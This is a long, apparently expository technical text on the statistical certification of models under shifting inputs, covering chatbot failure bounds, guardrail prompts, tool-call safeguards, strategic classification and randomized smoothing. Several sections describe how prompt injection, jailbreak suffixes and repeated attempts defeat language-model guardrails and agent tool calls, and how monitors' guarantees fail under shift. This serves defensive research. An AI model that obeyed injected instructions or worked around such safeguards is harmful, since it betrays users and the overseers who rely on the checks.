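Suppose the tax chatbot passed all 3,000 trials, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%, but it gives an absurd answer to one oddly worded question. Someone posts a screenshot, and people type in the same question to see for themselves. If that question makes up 1% of traffic, the failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the bound. The statistics were correct, and the chatbot is no worse at any question than it was during the test.

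The total variation distance between the old and new traffic is at most 0.01 in this example. By the earlier argument for coverage, the failure rate can rise by at most that distance, so it is at most 1.1%. This kind of bound was often far too pessimistic for the lender's intervals, but here it is almost exact because every copied question produces a failure. An extra percentage point matters little to a guarantee of 90% coverage, but it is ten times the failure rate allowed by a guarantee of 0.1%.

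The developer can correct the answer after learning of the screenshot. Strictly speaking, the corrected chatbot is a new model, and the old test covers it only if the correction changed no other answers.

Repeated tries cause a different problem, which arises even if the failure rate per question stays at 0.1%. A taxpayer who wants written support for a doubtful deduction might keep asking until the chatbot approves it. If the tries are independent and each fails with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tries is

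1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The certificate is still true, but it bounds the failure rate per question, and this taxpayer needs only one failure. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 tries below 5%, the developer would need a failure rate of about 0.005% per question. Certifying that rate takes roughly 58,000 trials without a failure.

Repeated tries and copying can also reinforce each other. A service that receives a million questions a day at a failure rate of 0.1% fails about 1,000 times a day. Through these failures, users find inputs that the test missed, and others can copy those inputs.

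### Limits on how much more frequent an input can become

Part of the guarantee survives if no input becomes much more common than it was in testing. Suppose that Q(x) ≤ B · P(x) for every input x, so that no input becomes more than B times as frequent. Adding this up over the failing inputs gives

Q(F) ≤ B · P(F).

With B = 5, a certified failure rate of 0.1% becomes 0.5% after users adapt. A developer who wants 0.1% after adaptation has to certify 0.02% beforehand, which takes about 15,000 trials without a failure instead of 3,000.

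A value of B is hard to justify, but one case where it can be done is a change in the mix of a few known groups. Suppose that 2,400 of the 3,000 test questions came from employees and 600 from self-employed people. The self-employed share can rise from 20% to at most 100%, so B is at most 5, provided that each group keeps asking the same kinds of questions. Using only the self-employed group's results gives the same answer, since 600 trials without a failure give a 95% bound of 0.5%. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, study this situation for protection systems, where the frequencies of different classes of demand may differ between testing and operation.

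The developer can also monitor the mix of users and test more where it has shifted. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) does this with a formula. A class that makes up a share s of use and has passed t tests without a failure adds s/(2 + t) to the estimated risk. For the chatbot, the initial total is about 0.067%, which is lower than the 95% bound because the formula gives an average estimate. If the self-employed grow from a fifth of users to half, the total rises to about 0.104%. About 490 more failure-free tests on their questions would bring it back to about 0.067%.

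Operators can sometimes enforce a limit themselves. A hospital that runs its model on every admitted patient controls which cases the model sees, so outsiders can't submit the same case a thousand times. A service can cap requests per account, which limits repeated tries, though people can open more accounts.

A useful B is hard to defend for free text because there are so many possible messages that each one had a negligible probability in testing. If the copied question made up one ten-millionth of the test distribution and rises to 1% of traffic, then B is 100,000, and the bound on the failure rate exceeds 100%. If the question could not have come up in testing at all, no finite B exists. Grouping messages by topic makes B small again, but only by assuming that people keep wording their questions within each topic as before, an assumption that copying breaks.

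### Certificates for language-model guardrails

Several recent papers apply these methods to language models, whose users choose their inputs freely. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, certify guardrails, filters that block or allow messages. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model whose system prompt (its standing instructions) determines what it blocks. They look for a prompt that lets through as many harmless messages as possible while missing at most a share α of attacks.

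Their simpler procedure generates 20 candidate prompts from training data, then computes an exact binomial bound for each on separate attack examples, with the allowed failure probability δ = 0.10 divided by 20. On a dataset as small as one of theirs, with 149 attack examples, a prompt can miss at most five, or 3.4%, and still qualify for a target miss rate of 10%. The procedure found no certifiable prompt in four of twelve settings for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

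The second procedure, called CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to the test results. Ordinarily this would invalidate the bounds, because the prompts would depend on the test data, so CRISP receives only coarse answers about that data and stops when a budget for such answers runs out. It certified a prompt in all twelve settings. On one dataset, with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge and a target of 10%, the prompt missed 1% of attacks on new test data and let through 78% of harmless messages. With a target of 30%, it missed 18% of attacks and let through 89% of harmless messages. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the procedure on 50 random splits with a target of 20%. It certified a prompt in 49 of them, and all 49 prompts met the target on test data.

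These results support the statistics when the test and calibration examples come from the same source. Jawad and colleagues state that the certificate does not cover repeated attempts and that a change in the mix of attacks, the user population or the judge model can invalidate it. When they counted an attack as successful if any of up to 100 varied attempts got through, a CRISP prompt with a 10% target missed no more than 7% of attacks. Far more attacks would have succeeded if the attempts had been independent, so the outcomes for variants of the same attack were probably strongly correlated. But the experiment used only 30 attacks, and two successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

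### Certificates for tool calls

An average can also hide failures concentrated in one part of an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act through tool calls. A call to send an email, for example, has separate fields for the recipient and the text. A failure occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the safeguard allows the change. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or a payment account, made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on failures across all fields therefore permits a failure rate of about 8% in these fields. The factor is one divided by the group's share, just as B = 5 came from the self-employed share of a fifth. On one benchmark, a safeguard with a 10% overall limit had an overall failure rate of only 2.9%, yet it allowed the change in every attacked field of this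 kind.

Rahman and colleagues instead apply conformal risk control separately to each role that a field can play. Because of the added 1 in the formula, they cannot certify a target below 1/(n + 1) with n examples of a role. For destination fields, they had between 145 and 531 examples for each of six models, enough for a 1% target, and measured failure rates of 0.0% to 0.3%. Credentials had at most 22 examples per split, too few for a 1% target, so the researchers could certify them only as part of a larger group. A certificate for the group does not ensure a 1% rate for credentials alone.

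In a replay of recorded runs, the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 35.1% without any defense to 9.9% when the safeguard rejected every call it flagged. Restoring the flagged fields to trusted values raised the share to 25.2%.

Rahman and colleagues are unusually strict about the word "certificate", using it only when calibration and test data are exchangeable, or after recalibration on labelled data from the new conditions. When they froze their thresholds and applied them to eight new combinations of models and attacks, the failure rate was zero in all eight, within the 2% limit, but they describe this as empirical compliance rather than a certificate. Their formal bound for such cases adds the total variation distance to α, and they consider it useful only if that distance is known or tightly limited.

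### When no certificate is possible

A system that may decline to answer can meet a target that its overall error rate exceeds, but only by declining often enough. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Let μ be the error rate if the model answered everything, and suppose it answers a share a of inputs with an error rate of at most α. Even if it would have been wrong on every input it declined, μ is at most αa + (1 − a). Rearranging shows that the share it declines, 1 − a, must be at least

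(μ − α) / (1 − α).

If a model would fail on 24% of inputs (μ) and the target failure rate among the inputs it answers is 10% (α), it has to decline at least 15.6% of all inputs, however good the calibration method. So if users move towards harder questions and μ rises from 8% to 24%, a system that could have answered everything now has to decline nearly a sixth of its inputs to meet the same target.

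Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of 20% or lower. Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of them, and the most powerful of three methods certified 80. In the main experiment, no certified combination exceeded its target on test data from the same dataset. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and applied the threshold to another, the error rate among the answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. The new datasets were much harder, with error rates of 40% to 84% before any abstention, and updating the threshold online did not reduce the number of failures. Kotte describes the guarantees as "voided by shift", but the shift came from switching datasets, so the experiment does not measure how far real users would move a system's inputs. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also calibrates a safeguard for language-model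 outputs once before use, and its theorems assume that later batches come from the same distribution.

A monitor that Kotte ran on the same 16 cases never exceeded the target, because it declined to answer whenever it could not certify the risk. This required learning the correct answer even for inputs it had declined. Kotte proves that a system that sees outcomes only for the inputs it answers cannot offer this guarantee under arbitrary shift unless it never answers.

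## Learning bounds when people respond to the classifier

A test bounds the failure rate of one finished model. Developers usually choose that model from a large class of candidates because it made the fewest mistakes on the training data, and it may have done so partly by luck. PAC learning theory gives the number of training examples needed to make such luck unlikely.

### Sample size and VC dimension

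A learner receives n independent examples from a distribution P and returns a classifier from a fixed class, such as all rules that accept scores above some cutoff. The class is PAC learnable if, for every α and δ, some finite n is enough for the returned classifier's error on new examples from P to be within α of the lowest error in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same n must work for every P.

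Cutoff rules are simple enough to check by hand. Suppose applicants repay exactly when their score reaches an unknown true cutoff, and the lender sets its own cutoff at the lowest score among the repaying applicants in its sample. The lender then errs only by rejecting applicants who score between the two cutoffs. Take the band of scores just above the true cutoff that contains 1% of all applicants. If at least one sampled applicant falls in this band, the lender's error is at most 1%. The chance that all n sampled applicants miss the band is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299.

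For other classes, the sample size depends on the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cutoff rules have dimension 1 because they can accept or reject any single score, but no cutoff accepts a score of 5 and rejects a score of 8. Rules that accept an interval of scores have dimension 2 because they can label two scores in all four ways, but cannot accept the outer two of three scores while rejecting the middle one.

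A low dimension limits how many different labelings the class can produce. A class of dimension 1 can label 100 points in at most 101 ways, out of about 10³⁰ possible ways. With so few labelings available, a bad classifier is unlikely to match the sample by luck. Filmus and colleagues give the standard result for a class of VC dimension d. Up to a constant factor, the required sample size is

(d + ln(1/δ)) / α

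if some classifier in the class makes no errors, and

(d + ln(1/δ)) / α²

if none does. If d is infinite, no finite sample size works for every P.

These formulas assume that future examples come from the same P as the training data, whichever classifier the learner returns. In the cutoff example, the band that contained 1% of applicants during training must still contain 1% after release, and people in it must still repay. If applicants can raise their scores without becoming more able to repay, people from just below the true cutoff will move into the band and above it, and the lender will accept them.

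### The induced classifier

If the lender knows what applicants can do, it can account for their response by redefining the classifier. Let N(x) be the set of inputs that a person with original features x is able and willing to adopt in order to be accepted, including x itself. The redefined classifier, called the induced classifier, accepts x exactly when the published classifier accepts at least one input in N(x).

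Under pure gaming, the true outcome y stays the same, so the published classifier's error on people who respond to it equals the induced classifier's error on their original features. Those features follow P no matter what the lender publishes, so the ordinary formulas apply again, with d as the VC dimension of the class of induced classifiers. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) calls this the strategic VC dimension. To use it, the lender needs to know its training applicants' original features and which feature values each applicant could have reached.

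The response does not make cutoff rules harder to learn. In the earlier example, where applicants would add up to 2 points to reach a cutoff of 10, the induced classifier is a cutoff of 8. The induced classifiers are still cutoff rules, so their dimension is still 1, and the lender can offset the response by publishing a cutoff 2 points higher than it otherwise would.

### How a simple class becomes unlearnable

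Filmus and colleagues prove that even small moves by users can cause a large increase in the VC dimension. Their construction already works with two people and four classifiers. Each person has a single feature, with value 1⅓ for one and 2⅓ for the other, and can move by up to 1/3.

| Inputs the published classifier accepts | Person at 1⅓ | Person at 2⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected | Rejected |
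| 1.1 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 2.01 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 1.11 and 2.11 | Accepted | Accepted |

The person at 1⅓ can reach any point from 1 to 1⅔, which includes 1.1 and 1.11. The person at 2⅓ can reach any point from 2 to 2⅔, which includes 2.01 and 2.11. The induced classifiers therefore label the two people in all four ways and have VC dimension 2.

The published classifiers have dimension 1, because the decimals ensure that no two of them accept the same input. To label two inputs in all four ways, a class needs one classifier that accepts both and another that accepts only the first, so two classifiers would have to accept the first input. But people who can move by 1/3 can reach 1.1 as easily as 1.11, so the difference between these inputs no longer matters once people respond.

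The same construction works for n people and 2ⁿ classifiers, one for each group of people to accept. To get the full theorem, Filmus and colleagues build such a block for every n and every scale of movement, and place the blocks on the line without overlap. No two classifiers accept the same input, so the combined class still has VC dimension 1. But for any distance r > 0 that people can move, there are blocks of the matching scale for every n, so the induced class has infinite VC dimension. Making manipulation harder would shrink r but would not make the class learnable.

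The theorem shows that a low VC dimension and a short reach are not enough to prove that learning works, so any proof has to assume something more about the classifiers or about what people can reach. It does not predict that ordinary credit models will fail. No lender would use a rule that accepts only applicants with a score of exactly 1.11, and Filmus and colleagues acknowledge that such examples may look artificial.

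### Assumptions that keep classes learnable

Linear classifiers stay learnable if the same change in features has the same cost for everyone. If acceptance is also worth the same to everyone, people's responses shift the boundary by the same distance everywhere, and the induced classifier is again linear. Sundaram and colleagues prove that with p features the strategic VC dimension is at most p + 1, the ordinary VC dimension of linear classifiers. Their proof also covers people who value acceptance differently, including those who want to be rejected. They mention the early months of COVID-19, when some people without paid leave preferred not to qualify for a test.

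The result fails if costs can differ from person to person without limit. Sundaram and colleagues construct a two-feature case where the strategic VC dimension is infinite, even though everyone values acceptance equally. They place one point on a circle for each possible pattern of acceptances and rejections. Each person can reach the polygon whose corners are the points for the patterns that accept them. A line that separates one point from the rest then accepts exactly the people accepted in that point's pattern.

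Costs differ among real applicants. A self-employed person, for example, can adjust their reported income more easily than a salaried one. If applicants fall into a few known groups, each with its own cost function, the bound on the dimension grows only in proportion to the number of groups. A set of people that the induced class can label in every way contains at most p + 1 people from each group, so with g groups the dimension is at most g(p + 1). With ten features and five groups, the bound is 55 instead of 11.

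*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) allows any class of classifiers and any costs, but limits how many inputs each person can move to. It describes these options by a manipulation graph, which has a node for each possible input and an arrow from x to x′ if someone at x can move to x′. If at most k arrows leave each node and the original class has VC dimension d, the induced dimension is at most of order d log(kd).

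A counting argument shows why the number of options has such a mild effect. Suppose the induced class can label n people in all 2ⁿ possible ways. Their own inputs and the ones they can reach total at most n(k + 1). The published classifier's labels on these inputs determine who gets accepted, and a class of dimension d can label them in at most (e·n(k + 1)/d)ᵈ ways. This number must be at least 2ⁿ, which limits n. With d = 10 and k = 1,000, n can be at most 153. Raising k to a million raises the limit only to 260. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues also give examples in which the dimension does reach d log k, so some growth is unavoidable. In the construction by Filmus and colleagues, people could reach every number in an interval, so no finite k applied.

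The lender needs to know only the options open to the applicants in its training data, not the whole graph. If it doesn't know those options but has a finite list of candidate graphs that includes the true one, it can learn them by experiment. For each applicant in turn, it publishes a classifier that rejects only that applicant's current input, then observes where the applicant moves. A graph with far too many arrows would also be consistent with every observed move, so Cohen, Mansour and colleagues choose the consistent graph with the fewest arrows. The number of extra examples needed is of order k/α times the logarithm of the number of candidate graphs. The lender must also accept nearly every possible application while it learns, which could cost more than the gaming the procedure is meant to prevent.

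For continuous features, Filmus and colleagues also prove that the induced classifiers have finite dimension when the original classifiers and the reachable sets can be described by formulas with a fixed number of parameters, using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers linear and polynomial rules, decision trees of limited depth and neural networks of a fixed design, combined with most common distance measures. The induced classifier accepts x if x can reach some input y that the original classifier accepts, so it can be described by the same kind of formula. Any set of numbers described by such a formula consists of finitely many points and intervals, which rules out the endless repetition that the negative theorem relies on. The dimension can be infinite again if the formulas also use a function that repeats forever, such as the fractional part of a number.

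This result covers nearly every model that a lender might use, but its bounds on sample size are weak. The most general version includes a constant whose value the proof does not give. In an explicit version for polynomial formulas, the bound on the dimension grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, this bound is at least a trillion, so the theorem shows that learning is possible in principle but gives no useful guarantee for a particular training set.

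Another way to keep learning feasible is to change what counts as a mistake. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, also count it as a mistake when the classifier rejects someone who could gain acceptance by changing their features. With this loss, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable, although the learner may have to return a classifier from outside the class. The loss also penalises a classifier for making qualified people change their features before it accepts them. It still allows some manipulation, because forbidding it entirely would often be too strict. For example, if scores are whole numbers and everyone can change theirs by one point, any rule that accepts some scores and rejects others gives someone a reason to do so. A ban on manipulation would then allow only rules that accept everyone or reject everyone.

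A learnable class may still contain no good classifier. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) considers the extreme case in which everyone can reach every input. A classifier that accepts at least one input then accepts everybody, so the induced class contains only two classifiers, one that accepts everybody and one that rejects everybody. A learner soon finds the better one, but if half of applicants would default, both have an error rate of 50%. Learning bounds limit the gap to the best classifier in the class, and user adaptation can also increase that classifier's error.

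### Responses that change outcomes

If people's responses change their outcomes as well as their features, the lender can no longer compare the induced classifier's decisions with the outcomes in its old records, because some people who would have defaulted may now repay. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives a class with finite strategic VC dimension for which no finite amount of training data guarantees an expected error below 1/16 when people truly improve. Improvement can also make learning easier than gaming does, so results for one do not carry over to the other.

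Shrivastava and colleagues show that linear classifiers become learnable again if the learner has access to the outcomes people would have after responding to the classifier. Under their assumptions, the class of losses has a VC dimension below 11(p + 1) with p features, so the required sample size again grows in proportion to the number of features. A lender's old records do not contain these outcomes, so the lender would have to run an experiment or rely on a causal model.

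Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, instead assume that the learner knows how predictions change outcomes. The learner sees only data from before release. It must find a classifier whose error is within α of the lowest in the class, where each classifier's error is measured on the distribution that releasing it would produce. In their main model, the probability of a positive outcome changes from q to a·q + b, where the constants a and b have one pair of values for people who receive a positive prediction and another for everyone else.

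In one of their examples, a diagnosis affects the patient's health. Suppose a disease would progress with probability q, and a pessimistic prediction raises this to q + 0.2(1 − q), while an optimistic one leaves it unchanged. Predicting progression is then wrong with probability 0.8(1 − q), and predicting remission is wrong with probability q. The learner can estimate both from old records by counting each mistaken prediction of progression as 0.8 of an error and each mistaken prediction of remission as a full error. Kirev and colleagues prove that, when the constants are known, any class learnable in the ordinary setting can also be learned under the response by minimising this kind of adjusted error.

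The adjusted error also changes which prediction is best. Without the effect on health, the learner should predict progression when q exceeds 50%. With it, the threshold falls to 44%, because predicting progression makes progression more likely. If the prediction always caused progression, the most accurate classifier would predict progression for every patient and always be right. In experiments with simulated responses, Kirev and colleagues' method reached up to 100% accuracy when the effect was strong, by predicting the label that its prediction would cause. The guarantee is correct in such cases, but a hospital should not want the classifier that satisfies it.

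If the learner knows the constants only approximately, more data cannot remove the resulting error. Suppose the learner knows an interval for each of the four constants, and the lengths of the intervals add up to 0.2. For any learning method and sample size, some combination of data distribution and true constants makes the chosen classifier at least 5 percentage points worse than the best one, with probability at least one half. Using the midpoints of the intervals limits the loss from not knowing the constants to 20 percentage points.

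Learning is impossible if people's response to the classifier can be arbitrary. For example, all applicants of a certain type might repay under one response and default under another. The records from before release are identical in both cases, so whatever the learner predicts for these applicants is wrong in one of them.

Kirev and colleagues also allow changes in features, provided that no combination of features and outcome becomes more than M times as likely as before. The sampling-error terms then grow by a factor of M, so the required sample size grows by a factor of roughly M². Like importance weighting, this approach does not cover the case where applicants gather at a cutoff of exactly 10.

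### When the sample and the population respond differently

Many organisations try out a model on some users before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well results from such a trial carry over if those users have already reacted to the model. They allow any form of response in which a small change in the model or the current data causes only a small change in the next data, as measured by the Wasserstein distance.

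In the worst case, responses to the model make its predictions come true in the sample but false in the population. Suppose a model predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time. In the trial offices, caseworkers give up on people with a high predicted risk, who then stay unemployed. After the national release, other offices send such people to effective training, and they find jobs. The trial data make the model look more accurate than it originally was, while its predictions fail in the rest of the country. Retraining on the trial data would strengthen this false impression.

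The bounds in *Performative Learning Theory* depend on the response rate m/n, where n is the number of people in the sample and m is the largest number whose data change in any one round of predictions. When only the sample responds, the bound on the excess error has two terms that shrink as n grows and a third proportional to

(m/n)^(1/p),

where p ≥ 1 is the order of the Wasserstein distance. The third term disappears only if the response rate itself goes to zero. If 3% of people respond, it stays the same size for a sample of a thousand or a million. With p = 2, the bound depends on the square root of the response rate, which for 3% is about 17%. Repeated retraining can make this term grow exponentially if the data are sensitive enough to the model.

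Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the calculation with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. They took 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and trained a logistic regression with 28 features to predict who would remain unemployed. Within 14 days, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 people, a response rate of 3.0%. With 95% confidence, the error of a retrained model on the original population exceeds its training error by at most 0.3 nats, the units of logistic loss. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this bound and the response for 0.29, so a larger sample would hardly reduce it. The margin is wide, since a model that gives everyone a 50% risk has an error of about 0.69 nats.

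The records contain no predictions that job centres made at the time, and people's features can change in two weeks for many reasons. Counting every change as a response is safe for an upper bound, but the 3.0% therefore does not measure how strongly job seekers react to a model. Rodemann and colleagues call the study an illustration rather than an application.

They also used another 41,585 job seekers to simulate a policy that assigns training to the people with the highest predicted risk. They assumed that training always leads to a job, and varied the share of people who receive it from 1% to 50%. The bound on the gap between sample and population error rose with this share, which they interpret as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A higher bound means a weaker guarantee, but the model's actual errors need not increase. If the agency knew that training always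 works, it could include this in its predictions, as in Kirev and colleagues' approach, and much of the uncertainty would disappear.

Rodemann and colleagues recommend that organisations that do not know how people will respond release the model fitted to the original sample, before anyone reacted to it, and use the later data to estimate how many people will respond. With 1,816 responses among 60,147 people, their formula gives a 95% upper limit of 3.1% on the share of the population that will respond. This limit holds only if the trial users are a random sample of the population. A routing app tested only in San Francisco, one of their examples, would not meet that requirement if drivers elsewhere in the Bay Area have different alternatives to the predicted route.

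## Certified robustness to changed inputs

The guarantees so far bound an average error, so they depend on which inputs people submit. A certified radius r instead guarantees that the prediction for one input stays the same under every change smaller than r. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, provides such a radius for any classifier, including neural networks too large to analyse directly.

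### From noisy copies to a radius

Suppose a classifier f sorts inputs into two classes. Smoothing turns it into a new classifier, which predicts by vote.

1. The developer makes many copies of the input x and adds random noise to every feature of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. The developer runs f on every copy. The smoothed classifier predicts the label that f gives most often.
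3. From the vote count, the developer computes a lower confidence bound p on the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy.
4. If p exceeds one half, the certified radius is

r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the standard normal distribution function. Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the features.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and r is about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues usually used 100,000 copies and allowed a chance of δ = 0.001 that the radius is too large. If 99,100 of them get the same label, the exact binomial bound gives p ≈ 0.99. With only 1,000 copies and the same share agreeing, p drops to about 0.978 and r to about 1.0.

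To see where the formula comes from, suppose someone changes the input by a distance t. The developer knows nothing about f except p, so the proof has to find the f that would lose the most votes. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst case has a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to the change. Only the noise in the direction of the change then matters, and f gives the original label whenever that noise is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving the input by t towards the boundary lowers the probability of the original label from p to

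Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ),

which stays above one half as long as t is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of length 1 leaves the original label with at least 63% of the votes. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because f might really be the worst case.

With more than two classes, the radius can also depend on the runner-up's probability. If the two leading labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). At σ = 0.5, a label with 45% of the votes against 5% for the runner-up gets a radius of 0.38, whereas the two-class formula gives none. But to use this formula, the developer must bound several probabilities at once. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) shows that some earlier papers divided δ among these bounds incorrectly, so their certificates could fail more often than stated.

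The main drawback of randomized smoothing is the computation it requires. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that ten noisy copies are sometimes enough to show that an input cannot be certified, and gives a method that stops sampling as soon as the answer is clear. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids random votes by limiting how fast the network's output can change with its input. Its certificates have no chance of failure, but the developer has to build the network for this purpose.

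### Certificates and certified accuracy

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress that the radius measures only the distance to the nearest change of label, so wrong predictions can have large radii too. A lender that approves every applicant could certify every decision at any radius, but this would not reduce its defaults.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of a test sample that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. A change of length 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each on a 255-step scale. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Larger radii required more noise, which lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs from 67% to 44%.

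*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that a smoothed ImageNet classifier certified 70% of images at the small radius of 0.14. Only 56% of images were both certified and correctly classified, so one in five certified predictions was wrong.

### Changes inside the radius

Unlike a guarantee about an average, the individual certificate still holds when users adapt to the model. It covers every change within the radius, no matter how much users know about the model, how cleverly they choose their changes, or how many of them copy the same one. In the tax chatbot example, one screenshot was enough to make a rare failure common, but here users have no label-changing edit within the radius to copy.

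The lender sees only the submitted application, which the applicant may have changed. A certificate for that application is still useful because distance is the same in both directions. If the applicant's original features lie within the certified radius r of the reported ones, both versions get the same prediction, so the applicant gained nothing by the change.

Even inside the radius, the vote may be almost tied near the edge, and a model that abstains on close votes may then return no label. Each prediction also takes a finite vote over fresh noise, so it can pick the wrong winner with probability up to δ. As with the chatbot, the risk grows with repeated tries, so a service that allows many tries needs a much smaller δ or must store and reuse its first answer.

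### Changes beyond the radius

If acceptance has benefit b and each unit of distance costs c, an applicant will move up to b/c. A certificate with radius r covers every worthwhile change only if b/c is less than r. In the earlier example, applicants would move up to 2 points, so a radius of 1.16 is too small.

To certify a radius of 2 at σ = 0.5, the lender would need p = 0.99997, which takes about 220,000 noisy copies that all get the same label. It could instead raise σ to 0.86 and keep p at 0.99, but f would then have to give applicants consistent labels under much heavier noise. The lender could also raise the cost of a change. If document checks doubled c, applicants would move at most 1 unit and the radius of 1.16 would be enough, but the lender would have to measure how much the checks cost applicants.

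More computation cannot give people near the boundary a large certified radius. For a two-class linear classifier, Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing changes no predictions and that the radius equals the distance to the boundary. Suppose the cutoff is 10 and applicants will move up to 2 points to be accepted. A rejected applicant at 7 has a radius of 3 and no reason to move, but one at 9 has a radius of 1 and will move. The certificate identifies the rejected applicants who will respond, those between 8 and 10, but does not prevent them from doing so.

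The comparison with b/c also assumes that every feature costs the same to change. If a job title is easier to embellish than a tax return is to falsify, people can move furthest by changing the job title. The lender can correct for this by multiplying each feature by its cost per unit before adding noise. Anyone who spends at most b then moves a distance of at most b, so a radius larger than b covers them. Some changes have no sensible measure of distance, however. Cullen and colleagues give the example of rotating an image, which alters nearly every pixel but hardly changes what a person sees.

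### New applicants and improved applicants

Certified accuracy is an average over a test sample, so, like coverage, it changes when different people arrive, although every individual certificate remains valid. To save computation, Zargarbashi and colleagues use a certificate that holds only on average. They replace the large vote with a quicker check, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal risk control, which limits false approvals, where the check passes an input whose prediction someone has flipped by a change within r. In the ImageNet test, with false approvals limited to 5%, the number of model runs per image fell from 2,000 to 51, and the share of certified images fell from 70% to 56%.

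This guarantee holds for any change to an input within r, provided the unchanged inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data. It therefore covers small changes that applicants make to game the model, but not a change in who applies.

A certificate can also do harm when applicants really improve. Suppose a lender rejects 100 applicants and certifies each rejection within radius r, and 90 of them would have defaulted. Thirty of those 90 then pay down their debts and become able to repay, but their features change by less than r. The lender still rejects all 100, and its error rate among them rises from 10% to 40%. A larger radius makes this worse because it covers more real improvement as well as more gaming.

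### Opponents with known incentives

Certificates protect against an opponent who wants to cause any error, but few applicants want that. Someone who deserves a loan has no reason to turn an acceptance into a rejection, so a lender that assumes nobody will do this needs certificates only for its rejections. Such assumptions about what people want can be wrong. For example, some people without paid leave preferred not to qualify for a COVID-19 test.

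Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They used adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered to mislead it. Adversarial training gives no certificate, and the accuracy figures hold only for the attack algorithms tested. The images came from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. In one experiment, they assumed the opponent gains only when the model mistakes an animal for a vehicle or the reverse.

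| Training | Unchanged images | Opponent with the assumed incentives | Worst-case opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| For the assumed incentives | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| For the worst case | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Correct assumptions about an attacker's incentives raised accuracy under attack by 6 percentage points and accuracy on unchanged images by about 5. The same assumptions lowered accuracy by 12 points against a worst-case attacker. If these are the only two possibilities and only accuracy under attack matters, a developer should be at least two-thirds sure of the incentives before relying on the assumptions.

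The gain also depends on what the opponent wants. When the opponent preferred mistakes within a group, such as mistaking a cat for a dog, the gain shrank to 3 points, probably because worst-case attacks mostly cause such mistakes. Ehrenberg and colleagues also tried mixing other possible incentives into the training. This limited the damage from guessing the opponent's incentives wrongly, but worst-case training still protected better against the least favourable alternative.

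### Smoothing for language models

Normally distributed noise cannot be added to text, so defences for language models alter the text itself. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to obtain a response that the developer trained the model to refuse. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then returns one of the responses that agree with the majority. The method relies on the finding that the string added in some jailbreaks stops working after small changes.

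The certificate assumes that the added string fails whenever at least k of its characters change. The chance that a single altered copy defeats the jailbreak can then be calculated by counting. If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and the defence changes 24 characters at random, then with k = 6 an altered copy defeats the jailbreak with probability 97.8%. A vote among ten copies does so more than 99.99% of the time.

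Robey and colleagues call their assumption "simplifying". In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on two small open models from 2023, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that jailbreaks lose their effect gradually. Their revised certificate assumes only that the jailbreak succeeds in at most a share ε of the copies with k or more changes to the string. For one type of attack on Llama 2, they fitted the success rate after k changes as

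0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

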